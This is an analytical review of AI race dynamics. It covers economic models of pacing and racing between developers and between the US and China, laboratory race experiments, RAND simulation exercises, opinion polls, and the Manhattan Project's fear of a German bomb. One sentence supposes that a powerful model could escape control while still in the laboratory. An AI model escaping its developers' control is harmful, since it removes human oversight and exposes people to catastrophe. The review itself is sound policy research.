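Developers already above the threshold have a harder choice, because their existing models remain dangerous during a pause. In the example, two evenly matched developers keep racing unless safety would catch up within about five months.

In the equilibrium with pacing, a follower works at full speed until it draws level, and a leader that isn't too far ahead lets it catch up. Then both pace. Unlike a follower in a patent race, this one doesn't give up, because development costs it nothing. Its speed adds no risk because only the leader's capability creates risk.

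### How long a delay pacing can survive

So far, each developer has seen the other's progress immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* then adds an observation lag, L, which is how long a new model stays inside the company before it becomes visible, earns money and poses a risk. Under an agreement to pace, each developer keeps to speed g until it sees that the other has broken the agreement, and then races forever.

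A developer that cheats can therefore race unseen for a time L. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

(1 − w) × U + w × R,

where R is the value of both racing, U = 1/(r − a + gb + h) is the value of racing against a rival that never notices, and w = exp(−L/U). As the lag grows, w shrinks and cheating becomes more attractive.

In the example, U is 1.74 and R is 1.43. With a lag of one year, cheating is worth 1.56 years of profits, less than the 1.60 from pacing, so the agreement holds. With a lag of two years, cheating is worth 1.64, so the agreement fails. The longest lag at which the agreement holds is about 17 months. A developer that cheated for that long would gain a lead equal to about eight months of full-speed work, and would keep it after its rival began to race.

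The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 10% | None: pacing fails even without a lag |
| 15% | 4 months |
| 20% | 17 months |
| 24% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

The result also depends on how patient developers are. If they discounted future profits at 30 per cent a year instead of 75, pacing at a hazard of 20 per cent could continue despite a lag of about four and a half years.

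When developers see each other's progress only after a lag, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard, even where pacing is possible too. In the earlier result, where they see it immediately, a high hazard rules out racing. The results differ partly because the paper uses a stricter test in the case without a lag, where a plan to race regardless must still make sense if the rival slows down. At a high hazard it doesn't, because a developer that found itself ahead would want to slow down as well. In the case with a lag, the test is only whether either developer would gain by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed. The lag result therefore shows that two developers who expect each other to race could get stuck racing, but not that they would carry on if one of them slowed down.

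Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could work inside companies and report on their progress. In the example, cutting the lag from two years to one would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it, since each developer might still expect the other to race.

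The two economists wrote about companies, but they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In the version with a lag, they assume that a model is harmless until its developer releases it. This assumption fits both cases badly, because a powerful model could escape control or fall into the wrong hands while still in the laboratory.

### If stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, each developer can stop only once, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Each wants the other to stop first, because the one that continues a little longer ends up ahead. If both know that the other is rational, they eventually stop unless news of a stop travels extremely slowly. In the paper's main example, if one unit of time is a year, a continuing race would bring disaster after one year on average, and an endless race is an equilibrium only if news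 of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

The result changes if each developer suspects that the other would never stop. Suppose each sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the two can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 7 months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, although two developers who are willing to stop may still fail to do so.

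Faster news at first makes matters worse because each developer can keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Once news is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow. Better monitoring can therefore do harm, but in this example only if each side puts the chance that the other is willing to stop between about 7 and 12 per cent.

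### Whether a worse disaster would restrain anyone

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a greater danger makes restraint easier. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their one-shot model of racing and pausing. They measure the harm from losing control of superintelligence, C, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe victory. In their model, the lowest C at which each state would pause depends on the gap between the states.

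The table assumes that the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low. In the last two rows, the leader is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing while its rival pauses.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level rivals | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader | At any cost | C above 1.4 |
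| Laggard | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Suppose that losing control would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Two evenly matched rivals might both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. With the gap between them, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause too. A lead can therefore remove the need for trust. But if losing control would be only three times as bad, the leader still pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and his co-authors call "subversion".

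*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues instead that the size of the disaster makes no difference to when rivals deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, gains a safe technology worth V. Otherwise, both sides lose D. If the second to deploy gains nothing, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

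For example, let I be 10, π be 70 per cent and D be 200. A country would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than about 14, but it expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 100. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 50, the country deploys and expects to lose 35, because it would expect to lose 60 if its rival deployed first. A larger D widens the region.

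The result is worse if each country thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. If a country puts its own chance of success at 70 per cent and its rival's at 60, it would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, to keep its rival from doing so. Greater fear of disaster then makes it hurry more. An alarming report about a rival's safety record could therefore make a country race faster.

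But Tan compares leading only with following. If neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 35. Tan leaves this option out because he argues that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy if you don't. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which countries choose whether to race at all. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rival would wait if you did. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that depends on what each side can see and how it responds, whereas Tan assumes the rival would not wait. His thresholds also come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment, even though he describes a race in continuous time.

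Tan finds that sharing the prize can close the suicide region. With the numbers above, the winner would have to give the follower about 46 per cent of the value of AGI.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Rivals could move too fast even if there were no prize for being first, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate this motive from competition for the prize. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on research. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, and finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

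| Conditions | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't improve the chance of the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same research share for all | 69 months | 6% |

Taking away the reward for speed first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91 per cent. The contest's share is smaller if the other motive is removed first. If each company counted all of the danger it created but still competed for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would be 33 per cent, and the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the 69 points. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, but it would be 44 per cent if a full-speed race carried a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead of 75.

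In this model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by only 2.5, so rivals might hurry a great deal even if coming second still left them a reasonable chance of the prize.

However, these figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their compute on research. This partly builds in a strong contest, because the other motives are too weak to explain such a fast race.

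Gan's model has no foreign competitors, but it gives some idea of how adding one might affect a race. A race between two companies takes 28 months and has a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe. With three companies, it takes 18 months and the probability rises to 75 per cent. If the third company were foreign, its presence would explain much of the hurry, but the other two would still race without it.

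Like Stafford and colleagues, Gan finds that competitors partly offset safety measures. If a rule made every company spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing companies would put all their remaining compute into research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent, still far above the 6 per cent under a common rule on research.

### Where the models agree and what nobody has measured

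In four of these models, restraint becomes harder the more a side loses when its rival wins. Stafford and colleagues represent this loss as enmity, Roussel and colleagues as the winner's advantage, Tan as the follower's share, and Gan as a commercial prize. By this logic, a country that learns of a strong foreign programme has more reason to hurry if it believes second place would be ruinous. In the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh, where nobody wins outright, restraint can become easier if each side's progress does more damage to the other's profits, because both then lose more by racing. None of the models implies that a country must hurry in every case.

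The models differ on what the trailing side does. It gives up in a patent race, gambles in *Safety Not Guaranteed* if it is hostile and capable enough, and catches up harmlessly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. These differences come largely from assumptions about cost and danger. Patent research is expensive, so a likely loser saves its money. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe assume that the side with less knowledge has the more dangerous technology, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable models are dangerous. Both assumptions are somewhat plausible for AI. A country a year behind would have weaker AI models, but it might also understand them less well and have spent less time on precautions. Whether a leader should welcome or fear a rival's progress depends on which effect is larger.

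Seeing a rival's progress with little delay helps two developers who can adjust their speed and punish cheating, but it can hurt two who distrust each other and can stop only once. In Tan's model, seeing a rival's progress sooner would not help unless it changed the belief that the rival was bound to deploy.

None of these papers estimates its main quantities from data on the United States and China. Nobody has measured how much each government prefers its own success to the other's, how quickly the danger grows as capabilities outrun safety research, or how fast that research is advancing. The observation lag should be easier to measure, since a developer knows when it built and released a model, but a foreign government usually sees only the release. Even an exact figure for the lag would not show whether pacing could last, because the tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard. In the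 worked example, raising the hazard from 15 to 24 per cent a year lengthens the tolerable lag from four months to almost four years, and estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ by far more than those two hazard figures do.

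## Experiments, simulation games and opinion surveys

The race models assume that each side works out its best choice and makes it. To test whether people respond to a rival this way, researchers have paid volunteers to race each other and have put officials through simulated crises. Pollsters have also asked voters what they would give up to stay ahead of China.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (2026), online volunteers played in pairs, each running an imaginary company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player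 who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round, 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe raised the winner's risk of a setback, in which it would lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Where the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

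Since every Unsafe move adds the same half step, the player who chooses Unsafe more often wins. In the models' terms, decisiveness is at its maximum. The table shows a player's expected points from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Choices during the race | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
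| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Even in the group with the highest maximum risk, a single Unsafe move was tempting because it won the whole prize at a risk of only 10 per cent. But if the rival also played Unsafe and the two kept matching each other, both could end up far worse off than if they had stayed safe. In the 10 per cent group, however, two players who chose Unsafe could expect to earn slightly more than two who stayed safe.

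Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, which they measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

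Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the researchers added the group after seeing the first results, and recruited a different mix of people for it: 69 per cent came from South Africa, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant.

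### Copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that players copied each other. Their regressions estimate the odds of an Unsafe choice, meaning the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe. In one of the simpler regressions, the estimated odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.863). In the fullest one, they were about 1.8 times as high for players who had themselves just chosen Safe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

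The evidence for copying is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, where the coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057). This regression gives each pair its own baseline, so some of the apparent copying may just reflect pairs in which both players chose Unsafe often throughout. But the software matched strangers at random, so a shared habit may itself have started with one player copying the other.

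Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but all these factors together explain only a small part of the variation in players' choices. The researchers also built a model in which players follow one of four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The model fits the data best when players respond only weakly to payoffs. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, its only equilibrium has both players starting with Safe and copying each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe.

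### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. The effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The estimates below are sums of coefficients from the fullest regression.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Coefficient for being one step further ahead | Change in the odds of Unsafe for being one step further behind |
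|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | up 34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | up 8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | down 16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | down 19% |

Falling behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe mainly when both had just played safe, and the result is borderline. The coefficient on position is −0.296 (p = 0.048). It shrinks to −0.238 (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out what players did in the first round, and it is −0.286 (p = 0.064) in the registered type of regression. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were instead more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect in every situation, the coefficient also has the opposite sign (+0.106) but is just short of significance.

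One difficulty is that players' own choices put them ahead or behind. Someone who is one step behind has made two fewer Unsafe moves than the rival, so naturally cautious people tend to fall behind and stay cautious. This could hide a real fear of falling behind. To measure that fear properly, an experimenter would have to give randomly chosen players a head start.

The rules also gave players who were far behind a reason other than fear to be reckless. Only a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and earn more points each time without any risk. A country that lost an AI race would have no such protection from a disaster caused by its own hurried system.

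In most race models a disaster hits both sides, so a country might let a careful rival win because an unsafe race would be worse for both. Players in this experiment had no reason to do that, since a rival's recklessness could hurt them only by helping the rival win. But they also bore all the harm from their own risks, which should have made them more careful. The results don't show which difference matters more.

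Every participant had a rival, which is the experiment's most serious gap on the question of whether a rival makes people hurry. Participants could also see the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how people respond to a rival's conduct, but none about what they would have done without a rival or without information about it.

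### Patent races in the laboratory

Economists have run experiments on patent races for decades, and some of these experiments assigned head starts. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of players choose no effort, low effort or high effort in each period until one of them reached a fixed level of knowledge and won a prize. Higher effort cost more. Players started level in some races, and one started ahead in others. They tried hardest when they were level, less hard when ahead, and least when behind. They also wasted more money in races that started level. This fits the theory that a visible gap makes both sides race less hard.

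An earlier experiment gave that theory less support. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested the model by Harris and Vickers and found that leaders invested no more than close followers. The race also didn't fade into a monopoly as the gap widened, although the model predicts that it would. If officials behave like these players, a country could keep racing well after its lead had made the effort pointless.

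In an experiment reported in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) varied the level of competition by changing how much two firms at the same technological level could earn. Fiercer competition made evenly matched firms invest more in research and lagging firms invest less, especially when the race was short. Because the researchers controlled the level of competition, this is better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the AI race experiment. However, it is evidence about pace, since no player could save time by skipping a precaution.

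That difference may explain why followers slowed down in some patent races but may have become more reckless in the AI race. Players in a patent race saved money by giving up, whereas players in the AI race earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe development. Countries developing AI face both kinds of choice. A country that learned it was far behind might spend less on new data centres and still cut its testing, because testing also costs money.

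Cooperation between racers may also be hardest to sustain near the end of the race, when it matters most. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at the beginning than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finishing line. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was months away, an agreement to go slowly might come under the same strain. But when Silipo's players stopped cooperating, they gave up only shared research and did not risk a disaster.

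Experiments on contests in general suggest that people take greater risks when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes more of the prize. In their review of this work, Fernández Domingos and Han add that the results vary with gender, relative standing and whether someone won or lost earlier contests. The effect of the winner's share fits what the race models predict about enmity.

### Officials in invented crises

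Simulation games recruit players who know more about AI and foreign policy than these volunteers did. The best-known game about an AI race is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. After 43 games over four years, its developers concluded that a race generally emerges between the companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning that companies end up "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI.

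TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

The players chose the export ban themselves, which is some evidence of how experienced people act when they believe they are in a race. The moderator judged that the danger of war had increased. That may be right, but a game can't confirm it. The game's setting also influences the players, who know beforehand that the subject is a contest over powerful AI and that a session in which everybody agreed to go slowly would be dull. A race in most games is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from 43 games, especially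 as the conclusions rely on what the facilitators noticed and remembered.

A series of RAND exercises bears more directly on the effect of news about a rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president at a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted direct government support.

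Many of the responses would have sped up AI development. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. But they also questioned whether China's timetable was technically believable, whether the American company really had AGI, and whether the government had people who could judge these claims.

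The participants disagreed most about the value of being first. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up the United States or hold China back. Others put the safety risks first and were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. They had all read the same report about the same programme, so the news alone did not determine their recommendations. In the models' terms, the recommendations also depended on enmity and on how decisive the participants thought the race was.

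Like the AI race experiment, the exercise had no comparison group. All participants heard about the Chinese programme before they heard about the American company, so the exercise can't show how many of their recommendations the Chinese programme caused. Some recommendations, such as looser energy rules, already had supporters for other reasons. All participants also played the American side. A Chinese team might have explained that it was responding to the Americans, or might have been ready to negotiate.

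*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of ten RAND exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. Girven, one of RAND's researchers on the series, calls the exercises a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. They are useful for this because they record the arguments that people in or near government find persuasive, including arguments that a questionnaire would not have included. But a few groups of invited guests can't show how common each view is among the officials who would make the decisions.

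### Messages about an arms race

Survey researchers can reach thousands of people and show different messages to different groups at random. Zhang and Dafoe's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) did this with Americans, years before most people had used a chatbot. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military systems. Some then read one of three short news articles:

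- one argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council;
- one warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk;
- one gave the same warning with an appeal to common humanity, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

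Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead of China made no clear difference. News of a rival may still affect opinion. All respondents, including those who read no article, had just learned that an arms race was under way, so comparing the groups can't measure the effect of that news. The Musk and Hawking articles both warned of war, so the gap between their effects is odd and suggests that the wording or the speaker mattered as much as the warning.

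On average, Americans weakly agreed with both an arms build-up and talks with Beijing, and many saw no conflict between them. Answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A politician could have cited the survey in support of either policy.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46 per cent rated its research above average or best in the world, compared with 52 per cent of those asked about China. Yet at the time 42 per cent of the world's AI companies were American and 23 per cent Chinese, and one study put China's overall AI capability at about half that of the United States. Respondents were therefore judging an arms race while mistaken about who was ahead. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing how accurate information about both countries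 would change opinions. Such a test would address the effect of good reporting much more directly than a test of slogans, but the later polls on AI and China described below did not try it.

### What American voters would give up

Polls on the race with China give very different impressions depending on whether the question mentions a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. Asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, 37 per cent answered 10 out of 10 and 72 per cent answered at least 6. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 per cent answered 10 and 72 per cent answered at least 6. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that the country must win. But the survey included no question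 about what people would sacrifice to win, and most people will call a good thing important when they don't have to give anything up for it.

In the survey, people who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that fear of Chinese leadership comes more from a general view of China as a competitor than from fears about AI. If so, better information about AI alone might not calm the people who are most alarmed.

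When pollsters do mention a downside to stricter AI rules, most voters still prefer them. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though their support was weaker than that of Democrats and independents. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority had already preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. The same voters also supported keeping the American lead and slowing down China's AI development.

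A poll's wording can push people towards caution. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, asked 1,040 people to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question defined that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who mainly feared China could have chosen it for that reason. In the same poll, 63 per cent thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

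Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a March 2026 poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that America must lead China in technology. The poll has a similar problem with its sponsor, because the Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of creative organisations and AI threatens the jobs of many of the people it represents. The poll also compared only how popular the positions were, which doesn't show which one a voter would give up if they conflicted.

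The Change Research result is the most useful of these because the poll specified what would be lost and the company has no declared position on AI. But the loss was hypothetical. A voter who accepts losing the lead in April may feel differently just after a Chinese laboratory announces AGI. The RAND exercise suggests that such news would split experts, and it might split voters too.

### A survey that reached China

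Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal would improve either people's safety from AI harms or innovation in AI. The proposals also varied at random in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each affected respondents' choices.

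Across all seven countries, people chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. The preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace or policing, even though the introduction to the warfare questions mentioned battlefield advantage and a rival's progress should worry people most in war.

The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States. The 2,036 respondents in China also preferred safety, but the effect was too weak to be statistically significant (p = 0.072). Yet they were among the strongest supporters of having any regulation of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about the growth that technology brings. That motive would be separate from any wish to beat the United States, but the survey didn't mention foreign competitors, so it can't show whether rivalry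 affected the answers. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to depart from the official line.

Rivalry is more likely to explain the answers about international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, Americans showed no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation. The researchers compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's views also reflect their country's competitive position. Public support for an agreement to slow down therefore seems weakest in the two countries whose agreement would matter most, although most Americans and many Chinese people want AI to be safe.

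### Volunteers, voters and the people who decide

Lundgren and Tallberg give some direct evidence on how well the public's views represent those of powerful people. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety over innovation, but less strongly than other respondents did. Ministers and chief executives have even more of these advantages, so polls of the general public probably overstate how cautious such leaders are. People who choose to run a frontier developer may differ even more from the public, since someone who thought the technology too dangerous to build would be less likely to apply for the job.

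Voters' preferences also have limited influence on what governments do. According to Jones, competition with China is one of the main drivers of American AI policy, and perhaps the main one, while voters care more about guardrails. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise find that the American approach, which emphasises innovation, is further from what people want than any other major power's. So the polls are poor predictors of whether the United States will race, but they do suggest that the public isn't forcing it to, and that a president who accepted a smaller lead for the sake of safety might lose fewer votes than advisers fear.

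The volunteers in the AI race experiment have less influence over real AI races than the voters do. They were 28 years old on average, 44 per cent of them came from South Africa, and they could lose only a few pounds from a setback. Decisions at a company or ministry involve many people, which may reduce the impulsive copying that one person shows in a 20-minute game. Involving more people may also add pressures that the game left out, such as a department's need for a foreign threat to justify its budget.

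Copying is still the finding most likely to hold outside the experiment. As Fernández Domingos and Han point out, people in many other repeated games tend to treat a partner as the partner last treated them, so the pattern doesn't depend on this one group of volunteers. But players can only copy recklessness they can see, and the participants learned after every round whether the other side had chosen Safe or Unsafe. American and Chinese developers seldom see how long a rival tested a model or which precautions it skipped, and must guess from rumours, leaks and the rival's own statements.

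## Weapons programmes driven by beliefs about a rival

Governments were guessing about rivals' hidden weapons programmes long before AI. The United States feared a German atomic bomb during the Second World War and a huge Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. In the 1970s the Soviet Union suspected the United States of secretly breaking a ban on biological weapons. In all three cases the rival was doing far less than feared, and the fear helped to drive a dangerous programme in the fearful country.

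### A race with Hitler

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. Physicists who had fled the Nazis saw that this might make a bomb possible, and in August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt. According to the US Nuclear Museum, many people believed Germany might be up to two years ahead.

Despite this fear, a badly run American committee made slow progress for about three years, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Its head filed away an important British report on the bomb, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. The government then committed itself to the project, and spending rose from about $15 million over three years to $1.8 billion over the next three.

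The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog Restricted Data that American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production. The more feasible a bomb seemed, the more they worried that Germany was already building one. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about the German project, but assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. His warning also supported the faster programme he wanted.

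That same month, German leaders decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), their advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and other arms production needed the materials and workers. The New York Review of Books reports that the whole German effort involved about a hundred scientists, in groups scattered over several cities.

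The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Ord believes that if they had known how much progress the Americans had made, they would very likely have expanded their own project. The Americans therefore hurried, and the Germans did not, because neither knew how far along the other was. As in the models of a single race, disclosure could have either intensified or eased the race.

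The essay *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the American sprint to build the bomb brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of national income on them. The decade is a guess, but the sprint certainly helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole designs from the American project and which tested its own bomb in 1949.

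### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more heat and might spread until the whole atmosphere burned. When Compton heard of this, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance. He considered even a Nazi victory less bad than burning the atmosphere, which the race models represent as an enmity below 1.

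The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation. A 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that the losses always exceed the gains. But the report came a year after the first test and still called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the risk had been above three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* expresses doubt that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure.

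Accounts differ on how reassured the scientists were. According to Ord, the first calculations convinced Teller, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and others worried until the test was over. Ord credits the project with taking the danger seriously, but criticises the check because secrecy kept out independent reviewers and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory made a serious mistake in a related calculation, and a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

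The race with Germany doesn't seem to have prevented the check, though wartime secrecy weakened it. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945, but the project had a new deadline. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that a delay would have sent President Harry Truman into talks with the Soviet and British leaders at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

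### When the Americans learned the truth

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the discovery to that summer. British agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that this evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not yet rule out a German weapon.

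An American mission called Alsos then followed the Allied armies into Europe, where it seized documents, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves wasn't entirely convinced until the following spring.

One scientist, Rotblat, left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos because of the news. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that once Germany was out of the race, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had forbidden him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

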